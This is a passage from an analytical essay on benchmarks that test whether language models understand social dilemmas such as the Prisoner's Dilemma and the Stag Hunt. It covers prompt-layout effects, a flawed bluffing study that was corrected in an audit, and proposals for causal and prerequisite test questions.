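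GT-HarmBench does not measure the ability to recognise the game. Cobben and colleagues also tested whether the models could name the game and find its equilibria. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, named the right game 11 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 96 per cent. On the benchmark, Llama succeeded in 76 per cent of the scenarios with readable answers and GPT-5.2 in 63 per cent. Across the twelve models with both scores, the correlation is slightly negative (about −0.2), mostly because of Llama.

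The models' written reasoning suggests that their goals matter more than how well they understand the game. Two annotators labelled 60 reasoning traces without knowing the outcomes. The first found talk of maximising one's own payoff in 33 per cent of the traces that led to the best total and in 89 per cent of the others. The second found it in 76 and 93 per cent. Their disagreement shows how loose the category is, but both found such talk less often in the traces that led to the best total. A model that tries to maximise its own payoff scores badly here, however well it understands the game.

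In the first version, adding explicit payoff numbers to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories raised equilibrium play by about 6 percentage points and lowered success on the joint total by about 4. For the current version, Cobben and colleagues removed the stories, leaving only a payoff table with options called A and B. Across 14 models, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell by 47 points.

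Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated on both sides in 98 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas presented as stories. When given only the payoff tables, it never did, and always played the equilibrium. With the tables, it still reached the best total payoff in 90 per cent of Stag Hunts and in every No Conflict game, so it was telling the games apart by their payoffs, which a fixed habit can't do. Its cooperation in the stories may come from a habit that the stories trigger, or from concern for the people in them.

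Llama 3.2 3B reached the best total in 77 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, 79 per cent of the Stag Hunt stories and all of the No Conflict stories. On the bare tables, its scores were 0, 1 and 0 per cent. Yet on those tables it also matched itself in every Coordination game and reached an equilibrium in every Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, so it would get a perfect score if judged only by equilibrium on those three games. A model that always gave the same letter would produce almost exactly the same results on the tables.

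The order of the options matters too. In Coordination, both players normally see the two options in the same order. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the order, all eleven models they tested matched less often:

- GPT-5.1 slipped from 90 to 87 per cent.
- Qwen3 30B fell from 88 to 67 per cent.
- GPT-4o fell from 69 to 52 per cent, which is about what coin tosses would give.

Part of the score depended on the layout of the prompt, but this doesn't settle how the models coordinate, because choosing the first option could be a thoughtful guess about what the other player will do. The measured drop for Claude Sonnet has also changed, from 52.7 per cent in the first version to 4 points in the current one.

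Some of the gains from adding mechanisms have an even simpler explanation. In the first version, the largest gain, 18 points, came from telling the model that a respected mediator recommended a particular option. That option maximised the product of the two players' payoffs, and in most of these games it also gave the highest total payoff, so a model that simply took the advice would improve just as much.

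Finally, each model plays with a copy of itself, which raises the scores of models that tend to cooperate. When Cobben and colleagues recombined the answers to pair every model with every other, average success fell from 63 to 57 per cent, and Claude 4.5 Opus lost 21 points, mostly in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They could do this without new runs because the prompts don't identify the other player, which also means that a high score can't show that a model adapted to its partner.

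### Errors in the test

Benchmarks also sometimes record the models' choices incorrectly. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) re-examined their own earlier study of 1,855 games between seven models. They checked the published results against the raw transcripts and withdrew many of those results.

The main fault was a limit of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) on each answer. Models that reason at length before answering often used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The program that extracted the moves then filled in a default move without warning, and the records didn't show which moves were defaults and which were real choices.

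In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that gave no usable answer was recorded as defecting by default. These defaults made up 78 per cent of Kimi K2 Thinking's recorded moves. Because its opponents mostly cooperated, the defaults earned it many points, and it won every game against the opponents whose data survived the audit. The first version of the study had credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing". In a sealed-bid auction, the default was half of the bidder's private value, which is also the equilibrium bid. Kimi K2 gave no usable answer 89 per cent of the time, so it appeared to bid optimally.

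The bluffing game had a second fault. Each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any claim at or above it. If the claim is a bluff, the claimant loses 4 points to the challenger. If it is honest, the challenger loses 2 points to the claimant.

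The first version compared the models' bluffing rates with a target of 0.340, counting only the rounds in which a player's number was 3 or lower. But Pechon-Elkins and Chun had derived this target from different payoffs than the ones in the game the models played. Solving the actual game gives an equilibrium in which players claim 5 or 6 when their number is 1, claim 3 or 4 when it is 2, and otherwise tell the truth. They therefore bluff on two of the three low numbers, so the correct target is 2/3.

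We can check this for a claim of 6. A player has a 1 with probability 1/6 and claims 6 half of those times, so the probability of a bluff is 1/12. The probability of an honest 6 is 1/6, so a third of all claims of 6 are bluffs. Challenging such a claim earns 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0 on average, so the opponent has no reason to prefer either challenging or staying quiet.

The data appeared to confirm the old target. By the last two rounds, the recorded bluffing rate had settled at 0.344, and the first version reported that models converged on the equilibrium. But the default move in this game was to claim 1 whatever the secret number was, so it never counted as a bluff. Defaults made up 99.5 per cent of Kimi K2's moves and 86 per cent of GPT-5-mini's, which lowered the average to the wrong target. Among genuine answers, the rate varied between 0.48 and 0.64 with no steady trend. Two unrelated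 mistakes, the wrong target and the inclusion of default moves, had together produced what looked like strong evidence of strategic play.

Another mistake reversed a result about wording. The first version reported that when the experimenters described the bluffing game in formal or minimal language, both of the models they tested stopped bluffing entirely. But the logs for those conditions lacked a field that the analysis needed, and the software reported the missing data as a rate of zero. The corrected rates are very different:

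| Description of the game | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original story | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Formal | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Minimal | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The change had no apparent effect on Claude Haiku, but GPT-4o mini bluffed about eight times as often without the story. Pechon-Elkins and Chun warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since each cell had only ten games and the descriptions also differed in other ways. Only the original used the word "bluff", and the others restated the range of legal claims each round.

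They also withdrew their headline claim, a correlation of −0.95 between skill at judging a partner's confidence and skill at the bluffing game. Without the invalid data, only four models had usable scores on both. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so even a perfect correlation could not have reached the usual level of significance.

### Better tests or less confidence

A defender of game-based tests can reply that these are reasons to build better tests. An empty answer doesn't show whether a model understands the game, and Kimi K2 might have played very well with a higher token limit. The fact that a cooperating program scored 88 per cent on GT-HarmBench doesn't show that Claude 4.5 Opus earned the same score by habit. Claude's play on the bare tables suggests that it can do more than cooperate by habit.

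I think this reply is correct that the faults don't show that any model lacks understanding, but do remove evidence that it has some. A reader of the original bluffing study had no way to know that. Experimenters can repair the tests fairly simply by keeping the raw answers, counting the empty ones, publishing the scores of a few trivial programs next to the models' scores, and including games such as Deadlock in which the usual habit fails. Block's argument would still apply to a repaired test, but far fewer simple processes could pass it.

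However, repairing a test won't always make language models look better. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun used only genuine answers, they found that a single fixed bluffing rate for each language model predicted its later choices at least as well as any of the equilibrium models they tried. Those rates ranged from 0.11 for GPT-4o mini to 0.73. In every language model where they could test it, the pattern of bluffing across the secret numbers also differed from the equilibrium. Departing from equilibrium can be sensible against opponents who depart from it too, but a habit would also produce a steady rate of bluffing.

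## The view that tests should ask about causes and prerequisites

Testers who doubt what a choice shows can also ask the player about the structure of the game, as Barman and colleagues' counterfactual questions do for science. For social dilemmas, two kinds of question are especially useful:

- A causal question asks what would happen to behaviour or outcomes if one feature of the situation changed. Would two players who now defect start to cooperate if a court fined defectors?
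- A prerequisite question asks what must already hold for cooperation to start or last. Do the players have to see each other's past moves, for instance?

A fixed habit does badly on these questions because the right answer keeps changing, even when all the questions are about the same game.

### One game under several rules

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Two players who care only about their own points and play it once will both defect. If a court takes 2.5 points from anyone who defects, T falls to 2.5 and P to −1.5, while R and S stay the same. Against a cooperator, a player now earns 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting. Against a defector, a player earns 0 by cooperating and loses 1.5 by defecting. Cooperation is now the dominant action, and the game has become Harmony.

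The result depends on whom the court fines. Suppose it acts only when a victim complains, so it fines a player who defects on a cooperator but does nothing when both defect. T is still 2.5, but P goes back to 1, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 2.5p + (1 − p), so cooperating earns more only if p is above 2/3. Two players who trust each other will therefore cooperate, while two who don't will keep defecting without being fined.

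The size of the fine also determines which game the players face. A player gains T − R = 2 points by defecting against a cooperator and P − S = 1 point by defecting against a defector. A fine on every defection must therefore exceed 2 points to make cooperation dominant. A fine between 1 and 2 points turns the game into Chicken, and a fine below 1 point leaves it a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Now remove the court and let the players meet repeatedly, each threatening to defect forever if the other defects once. By the formula in the first section, cooperation can last if the chance of another round, or continuation probability, is at least

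(T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5.

No threat can be harsher than this one, because a player can always get at least 1 point per round by defecting. So without a court, a continuation probability of at least 0.5 is a prerequisite for any equilibrium in which both players cooperate in every round. The threat also works only if each player can find out when the other has defected.

| Change to the game | T, R, P, S | Should a player who wants points cooperate? |
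|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 3, 1, 0 | No |
| Fine of 0.5 on every defection | 4.5, 3, 0.5, 0 | No |
| Fine of 1.5 on every defection | 3.5, 3, −0.5, 0 | Only if the other player is more likely to defect than to cooperate |
| Fine of 2.5 on every defection | 2.5, 3, −1.5, 0 | Yes |
| Fine of 2.5 for defecting on a cooperator | 2.5, 3, 1, 0 | Only if the other player cooperates with probability at least 2/3 |
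| No fine, but repeated play against the threat above | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Only if the chance of another round is at least 0.5 |

A program that always answers "yes" gets one of the six rows right, and a program that always answers "no" gets two. A program that relies on a general belief that fines make people cooperate does no better, because it treats all fines the same.

Testers can also combine changes. A fine of 0.5 doesn't change what players do in the one-shot game, but in repeated play it lowers the required continuation probability from 0.5 to (4.5 − 3)/(4.5 − 0.5) = 0.375. If the chance of another round is 40 per cent, the fine makes lasting cooperation possible. Similarly, letting the players talk first could help a great deal in the Stag Hunt, where a believable promise might raise p above 2/3, but it shouldn't help in the original one-shot game, where defecting is best whatever the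 other player does.

### Right answers and lucky ones

Suppose we ask a model whether a fine of 2.5 points on every defection would lead both players to cooperate. The right answer is yes, but a model can get there in more than one way:

- **Right:** "Yes. Defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, and the fine is larger than either."
- **Lucky:** "Yes, because people avoid doing things that get them fined."
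- **Wrong:** "No, because the fine is only 2.5 points and a defector earns 5."

The wrong answer comes from comparing the fine with everything the defector earns, when only the extra 2 points from defecting matter. The reason given in the lucky answer would apply equally to a fine of 0.5, so also asking about that fine would reveal the faulty reasoning.

A model can also get a numerical answer right by luck. When asked how likely another round must be for cooperation to last, it might answer one half only because that seems like a natural dividing line. If we raise T to 6, the answer becomes (6 − 3)/(6 − 1) = 0.6, and the guess fails. It therefore makes sense to ask questions in groups and give credit only when every answer in the group is right. Random guessing gets one yes-or-no question right half the time, but four in a row only one time in sixteen.

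### Early tests of the skills involved

Several tests from 2023 and 2024 already divided coordination into parts. Their prerequisites are mostly skills a player needs, such as reading a payoff table, while those in the fine example are conditions the situation has to meet. The two are related because a player who can't read the table can't say what a fine would change.

In *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) wrote three multiple-choice questions about each of 66 scenarios from four games. The games include Overcooked, in which two cooks make onion soup together, and Hanabi, in which players see only their partner's cards and give each other hints. The 198 questions, called CoordinationQA, cover the state of the game, what the partner intends or needs, and the best next action. All four are pure coordination games, in which the players share the same goal, so nobody is tempted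 to defect.

GPT-4 Turbo, the best model, correctly answered more than 80 per cent of the questions about the state of the game. No model reached 40 per cent on questions about the best next action, and some open models did worse than random guessing. The models could apparently describe a situation much better than they could act in it. But the questions about the best action are hardly causal questions, because, as Agashe and colleagues point out, a model faces essentially the same question at every turn when it plays.

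They also compared the answers with actual play and found that better answers tended to go with better play, but they tested only four models, too few to settle much. A small experiment in the same work is more informative. When GPT-4 Turbo had to interpret its partner's behaviour before choosing a move, it scored 13.3 out of 25 in Hanabi, compared with 10.3 without that step. The step seems to have helped, although specialised programs score about 24.

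*STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024) went further and mapped how skills depend on one another. It lists 64 "elements of rationality", from addition to choosing an auction, and links each to the simpler elements it requires. One element is the step-by-step elimination that solved the Traveler's Dilemma in the first section. It requires a player to read a payoff table, recognise that others have their own beliefs, find the best reply to a known action, and spot actions that are never worth choosing. The list also includes skills needed in the repeated version of the fine example, such as judging whether players can enforce a given payoff and choosing a strategy that punishes defection.

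GPT-4 Turbo wrote 24,500 questions covering 49 of the elements, and validators checked a tenth of them. GPT-4 Turbo also performed best of the 14 models tested. It did very well on easy questions but was no better than guessing from the ninth level of difficulty upward, and it did slightly worse than guessing when asked for the best reply to a known action. Models have improved a lot since then, as GPT-5.2's success at naming games in Cobben and colleagues' tests shows.

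The map of dependencies has held up better than the scores. Models nearly always did worse on an advanced element than on the simpler ones it requires, as expected. The notable exception was Nash equilibrium, where they did better than on step-by-step elimination, even though the map lists elimination as a prerequisite. Raman and colleagues concluded that their equilibrium questions didn't include enough games that need elimination. Without the map, the higher score would have looked like evidence of real skill. This is a strong reason to test prerequisites, because a model that passes the advanced test but fails the simpler one may have passed without the skill the advanced test is meant to measure.

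### Did the skills predict cooperation?

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested skills and cooperation in the same setting. In their simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model share a resource for up to twelve months. In the fishing version, a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit. The group can therefore take half the fish each month without reducing the stock. When the lake is full, that is 10 tons per fisher. If each takes 12 tons instead, 40 tons remain and double to 80. A second catch of 60 tons leaves 20, which double to 40, and the fishers empty the lake in the third month.

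Each fisher gains by taking more, but all of them lose if the fish run out. The models chose their catches privately, saw what everyone had taken, and then discussed it. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full year in 53 per cent of runs. Most of the smaller models used it up in the first month.

Piatti and colleagues also gave each model four separate tests of 150 problems. They then calculated how much of the variation in survival time between models each test accounted for (R², where 1 means all of it).

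| Skill | R² with survival time |
|---|---|
| Understanding how the simulation works | 0.69 |
| Choosing a sustainable catch alone | 0.92 |
| Calculating the sustainable limit when told that everyone takes the same amount | 0.76 |
| Calculating the limit without being told what others will take | 0.82 |

All four tests predicted sustained cooperation quite well. But these are correlations across models, and a larger model is likely to do better at most things, including both the tests and the simulation. The strongest predictor was the test of choosing a catch alone, which is also the closest to what a fisher does in the simulation. The test of how the simulation works, which is closest to a causal question, predicted survival least well. The gap between these two tests may mean little with so few models, but it doesn't support the idea that causal questions predict cooperation better than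 choices do.

Better evidence comes from changing a test and measuring the effect. In one experiment, the models received an extra sentence stating that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Average survival rose by four months. Piatti and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had failed to account for the long-term effects of greed. That may be right, but the sentence also gave the exact sustainable limit. The models could have cooperated more because the warning led them to account for those effects, or because they no longer had to calculate the limit. Giving the same warning without the number would help distinguish between these explanations.

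### Recognising the problem without being told

When a model is asked "what would a fine change?", the question already reveals that the fine is important. In ordinary life, nobody points this out. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models can identify the strategic problem without being told there is one. It has 223 workplace tasks, many with supporting files, and the instructions never mention game theory.

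In one task, a company pays developers for finding bugs, and the number of bugs found rises by 316 per cent. Every model praised the scheme's success, and none pointed out that the developers who wrote the code had found 67 per cent of the bugs, which suggests that the payments were encouraging them to create bugs. In another task, three attempts to make sales staff record accurate data have failed because accurate records weaken their control over commissions. Models tend to propose a fourth change of procedure without changing the incentives. Both tasks require a model to work out, without being asked, why people behave as they do and what would change their behaviour.

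Each task has five criteria, and a model that misses any of them scores zero. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 16 models, passed 27.9 per cent of the tasks. Maloo argues that models know the relevant concepts when asked directly but don't apply them unprompted. If so, a test with only direct questions would make the models look better than they are in practice.

But the evidence for that argument is incomplete. Maloo didn't run the same tasks with hints, which would show whether the models failed to recognise the problem or couldn't solve it. There is also no human baseline. The scoring is very strict as well. A model that met each of five criteria 80 per cent of the time, independently, would pass only 33 per cent of the tasks (0.8⁵). Some criteria require particular advice as well as recognition. In a task about a difficult employee with a history of suing, for example, a model fails if it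 sets any goals that depend on colleagues' cooperation, even though a manager might see the legal risk and still set such a goal.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the models to work out what a situation requires, but in a survival game called Alem, where teams of agents mine, build, trade and fight. Each episode has new rules for which tasks need several agents, how many they need, and whether the agents must act at the same moment or one shortly after another. An agent therefore can't succeed by remembering which tasks needed a partner last time. Some tasks are Stag Hunts, with a safe reward for acting alone and a larger one for acting together.

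The 13 language models averaged about 6 per cent of the maximum reward. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8 per cent of the reward available for ordinary tasks but 4.2 per cent of the reward for coordination. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8 and 17.5 per cent respectively. General skill at the game is evidently different from skill at coordinating in it.

Alem can also make coordination harder while keeping the map the same, which is close to changing a single feature. The language models' average coordination score barely changed (6.6, 7.0 and 6.9 per cent from easy to hard), while agents trained on the game for a billion steps fell from 22.0 to 17.6 per cent. The language models' scores had little room to fall, so this result doesn't show that they ignored the change. A few well-chosen questions would help explain why an agent failed to coordinate, because it may not have seen that it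 needed a partner, or may have seen this and got lost on the way.

### Scoring reasons and messages

Instead of asking separate questions, a tester can score what a model writes while it plays. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, do this for 24 games, which range from simple two-player dilemmas to poker and games with hidden roles. They tested 11 models and 50 people, and gave separate scores for actions, written reasons and messages to other players. On the hardest group of games, the scores out of 100 included these:

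| Player | Actions | Reasons | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

DeepSeek's model scored best in the table on reasons and worst on actions and messages. Xie and colleagues call this pattern "overthink-undercommunicate" and also find it in the other models built for long reasoning. People scored worst on reasons, but their three scores were more consistent.

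A high score for reasons doesn't show that the reasons were correct, though. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, rated general qualities, such as how far ahead a player looked and whether it considered its opponent, but did not check claims against an answer such as "at least 0.5". A fluent explanation with the wrong threshold could therefore score well, while a person who wrote "he'll get me back next time" might score badly despite having the right idea. Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of the players, but it rated several other models' reasons above its own, so it showed no obvious favouritism. Xie and colleagues claim only to measure the quality of stated reasons, which may not reflect how a model reached its move.

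### Working out the answer key

To mark questions about causes and prerequisites, test writers need to know the correct answers. In the example of the fine, they can work these out with a few lines of arithmetic. For larger situations, they could use causal diagrams of games, which let a program calculate the answers, but someone would still have to check that the diagram fits the story.

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) explains how these diagrams work. Squares represent decisions, diamonds represent payoffs, and arrows show what influences what. An arrow into a decision represents information the player has when choosing, so a missing arrow means the player lacks that information. To answer a causal question, we fix one variable at a new value, written do(Y = y), and solve the game again, usually for a Nash equilibrium.

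A diagram of the example with the fine needs two decisions, two payoffs and one variable for the fine, with arrows from the fine to both payoffs. If the court announces the fine, the diagram also needs arrows from the fine to both decisions, because the players know about it. When we set the fine to 2.5 and solve again, both players cooperate and get 3 points each, up from 1 without the fine. If the court keeps the fine secret and the players expect none, we remove the arrows to the decisions. The players then go on defecting and end up with 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 points each. A test writer could use this one diagram to write a question about each case and work out the answers.

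The method extends beyond fines. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) applies it to deterrence, where one side decides whether to send a warning and an adversary decides whether to attack. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) build a game from a causal model, treating each player's move as an intervention. This could help with questions about whose action caused a result, such as which fisher's catch emptied the lake.

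When a game has several equilibria, solving the diagram doesn't give a single prediction. In the Stag Hunt from the fine example, both players cooperating is an equilibrium, and so is both defecting. The answer key therefore has to list a conditional answer as correct, such as "they cooperate if each is confident enough that the other will", and a plain yes or no as incomplete.

None of the tests described so far combines causal and prerequisite questions about social dilemmas and marks the answers against a key of this kind. Such a test may exist, but the closest known tests cover other subjects. *CausalGame* (2026) tests causal thinking in games in general. *SocialReasonBench* (2026) shows models videos from a branching story game and asks what led to an event or what would have happened otherwise. It takes the correct answers from the game's record of its branches, which is a good way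 to check counterfactuals. Models did fairly well on basic social understanding but struggled with both kinds of causal question. This is a reason to expect difficulty with similar questions about social dilemmas, though the game's stories about androids are very different from payoff tables.

The parts of a combined test therefore exist: maps of prerequisite skills, situations that change every time, and methods for calculating answers. The test is still a proposal, so no results show that it would measure understanding better than play does.

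### Can a model memorise these answers too?

A model can memorise answers to questions about a game as easily as moves in it, and textbooks contain many of both. Changing the numbers in a question makes a memorised answer useless, but a model that has memorised the formula (T − R)/(T − P) can still work out the threshold for any Prisoner's Dilemma.

One response is to include cases where the familiar formula fails. Suppose the chance of another round is 0.9, but the players learn nothing about each other's moves or their own points until the game is over. The threat to punish defection is then useless because nobody can tell when to carry it out, even though cooperation can last according to the formula. The formula also fails if both players know which round is last, because backward induction then implies defection in every round.

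A model that handles all these cases has to know when the formula applies as well as how to use it. It may have learned that from a textbook too, but students also learn from textbooks, and we don't usually say that a student who can do this has only memorised the subject. The objection shows that easy questions are poor evidence, but not that questions are worse than games, which face the same problem.

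### Do questions reward talk over action?

There is good reason to worry that models may not act on what they know. Tewolde and colleagues saw GPT-4o identify a dominant action and then fail to play it, and Maloo describes models that can define a concept but don't notice when they need it. A company that wants a model to negotiate for it will care more about what the model does than about how well it would do in an exam.

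A tester could use both methods by asking a model what the fine of 2.5 changes and, in a separate session, having it play the game with the fine in place. If the model answers that cooperation is now dominant but then defects, it may not be applying that answer, or it may be pursuing something other than points. If it plays well but explains the fine's effect badly, its good play could come from habit. A tester who used only questions or only play would miss both mismatches. The separate session matters because answering the question first could improve the play, as the extra step did in Hanabi.

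Questions can also underestimate what a player understands. The shopkeeper who gives credit only to reliable customers might do terribly on a question about continuation probabilities, but she could probably say whether more customers would cheat her if they were all about to leave town. That is a causal question about repetition in plain words, and she can answer it with a prediction, without knowing any theory. Tests that use such questions would depend less on vocabulary, although they would still miss understanding that a player can't put into words.

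### What if there is no single right answer?

A fine of 2.5 points makes cooperation dominant only for players who care about nothing but points. Real people may react differently. For example, parents who feel guilty about collecting a child late from nursery might stop feeling guilty once they can pay for it, so a small fine could increase lateness. Someone who predicts this understands something important about fines, but their answer would be wrong according to a simple answer key.

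Test writers have dealt with this problem in various ways. Agashe and colleagues removed every question that seemed ambiguous. Raman and colleagues marked answers by a standard theory of rational choice, though they acknowledge that its answers aren't right in every circumstance. Where theory gives no clear recommendation, they suggest asking explicitly for a specific answer, such as a Nash equilibrium. Maloo's criteria mostly describe mistakes that a good answer avoids, because experts who disagree about the best plan may still agree that a certain plan would be a disaster.

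Stating the assumptions in the question solves much of the problem. The questions "What would players who care only about points do?" and "What would you need to know before predicting what real parents would do?" both have definite answers. A good answer to the second might mention the size of the fine, whether parents already feel guilty, and whether they expect others to pay it.

However, a question that states more of its assumptions leaves the model less to work out. Deciding which assumptions fit is often the hardest part of a real dilemma, and a test without ambiguous questions doesn't measure that. A high score on clear questions would be good evidence that a model understands fines, threats and repetition in games, but much weaker evidence that it could advise a nursery on what to do about late parents.

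## Do models respond to the payoffs or to the wording?

Testers can check whether a model's choices follow the payoffs by having it play a game with and without a fine. They can also make a payoff-preserving change, which alters the story, labels or layout (such as the order in which the prompt lists the options) but leaves the game the same. A model that follows the payoffs should then make the same choices. Its choices should change in a payoff-changing variant, where the tester alters the payoffs of a familiar game so that the well-known answer is no longer best.

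To pass this test, a model has to make the same choices when only the wording changes and different choices when the payoffs change. A program that always cooperates meets the first condition because its choices never change. A model that reacts to any unfamiliar prompt may meet the second by accident, because new payoffs also make a prompt look unfamiliar.

It isn't always obvious which changes preserve a game. Multiplying the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 by 100 doesn't change the best replies of a player who wants as many points as possible. But *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) includes an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread, and there permanent defection made up 27 per cent of the population at the smallest payoff scale and all of it at the largest. Translating the prompt more clearly preserves the game, since the language gives a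 player no obvious reason to cooperate more or less. Yet differences in how the models reacted to the language accounted for 17 per cent of the variation between conditions, more than the payoff scale did on its own.

### One game among executives and among friends

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt and Harmony to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, all now long out of date. They set each game in five stories: a summit between two national leaders, a meeting between two chief executives, talks on environmental rules between two industry leaders, a conversation between teammates who want the same promotion, and a conversation between friends looking for a compromise. Each model played each of the 20 combinations of game and story 300 times, as one-off games.

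Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, later read the cooperation rates for two of the stories off the published charts, so these figures are approximate:

| Model | Story | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Business | 9% | 13% | 17% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | Friends | 32% | 34% | 34% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | Business | 0% | 0% | 82% | 100% |
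| GPT-4 | Friends | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMa-2 | Business | 3% | 14% | 57% | 86% |
| LLaMa-2 | Friends | 91% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in none of its 300 business games and in 296 of its 300 games between friends, although the payoffs were the same.

In the business story, GPT-4 responded to only some of the payoffs. It defected whenever T was larger than R and mostly cooperated whenever R was larger than T, but the comparison between P and S made little difference. When Lorè and Heydari asked for its reasons, it often mistook other games for a Prisoner's Dilemma. LLaMa-2 cooperated more at each step from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Harmony, as if it used both comparisons. GPT-3.5 hardly distinguished the games, and in one explanation it treated 2 points as more than 3.

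These differences almost disappear when the players are friends. A tester who used only the friendship story would therefore think that GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 cooperate out of habit, even though the same models would seem to follow the payoffs if tested only with the business story.

### A score for stability

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues turn the first half of the test into a robustness score. For two stories, it is

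R = 1 − D(p, q) / log 2

Here p and q are the model's distributions of choices under the two stories, for example 0 and 99 per cent cooperation. D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far p and q each lie from their average. Dividing D by log 2, its largest possible value, gives a score from 0 to 1. If there are more than two stories, the score uses the pair whose distributions differ most.

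If a coin toss decides which story the model reads, the divergence divided by log 2 is the share of the information about the toss that the model's choice reveals. The score is 1 when the model plays the same way under both stories, because its choice then reveals nothing about the toss. The score is 0 when the model always cooperates under one story and always defects under the other, because its choice then reveals the result of the toss.

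Based on the rates in the table, GPT-4 scores about 0.05 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and GPT-3.5 about 0.93. (Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also publish figures with every effect reduced by 30 per cent as a precaution.) Yet GPT-3.5 is clearly the worse player. In the business version of Harmony, where cooperation was dominant, it lost points by defecting in four games out of five. It looks stable because it cooperated fairly rarely whatever the story or the payoffs.

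A program with a fixed habit scores even higher. If it always cooperates, p and q are identical, so the divergence is zero and the program scores a perfect 1. So does a program that always defects or one that tosses a fair coin every time. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also warn that a model can be stable because it ignores the game entirely.

They also describe a measure for the other half of the test, though they don't report any results with it. It assumes that a model cooperates with probability

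e^(λΔ) / (1 + e^(λΔ))

where Δ is how much more the model can expect to earn by cooperating than by defecting, and λ is its sensitivity to payoffs. At λ = 0, the model tosses a coin whatever the payoffs are. At a high λ, it nearly always picks the better option. But if we estimate λ from one game at a time, a program that always cooperates looks highly sensitive in Harmony and completely insensitive in the Prisoner's Dilemma. We need several games with different best answers to see that it has no sensitivity at all.

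### The same information in a different layout

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran both halves of the test. The benchmark, SILICA, includes a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, a public goods game, a bargaining game and two other games. It tests twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on a single consumer graphics card. Bin Tareaf published the analysis plan on 15 August 2026, about three hours before the first run.

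SILICA separates two kinds of change. The first presents the same information differently. For example, Bin Tareaf lists the two actions in the opposite order, gives the players names instead of letters, writes the history of the game as prose instead of a table, or puts the description of a player's character into bullet points. The second changes the content of the prompt or the set-up. For example, he tells the model that it is self-interested, calls one action "acting fairly" and the other "exploiting", or has the model reason step by step before answering.

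Presenting the same information differently shifted behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, and changing the content or set-up shifted it in 56 of 111. These counts include only shifts that were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and most of the altered versions had ten runs per model, so smaller effects could have been missed. Bin Tareaf also left out comparisons in which a model's behaviour never varied, which is sensible because otherwise every fixed habit would have counted as stability.

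Bin Tareaf calls it defensible for models to respond to content, but not to form. The second judgement is easy to accept. Swapping the order in which the Prisoner's Dilemma's two actions were listed did not change the game, but it lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, from 85 per cent to about 27, and Llama 3.1's by 40 points.

Most of the content changes also leave the payoffs unchanged, so the first judgement needs more care. Telling a model that it is self-interested gives it a goal, so it is reasonable that Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B stopped cooperating altogether. Calling an action "exploiting", however, adds a moral judgement without changing what anyone earns. When Qwen3-8B had to reason step by step, its cooperation fell from 100 per cent to about 1 per cent. It may have worked out that both players should defect in a game with a known last round, or it may have recited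 the textbook answer. The 56 shifts therefore show that content matters more than layout, but they do not show that the models were responding to payoffs.

A separate group found much larger effects of layout in stronger models. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had four commercial models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each model received a persona, a short description of the character it should play, which made it a strategic player who tries to maximise its payoff. The persona came as a plain paragraph, a list with descriptions or a table. In other runs, Ye and colleagues kept the persona the same and varied the framing of the game (standard, moral or about risk) or the layout of the history. These are the largest gaps in cooperation between any two versions when a model played a copy of itself, in percentage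 points:

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
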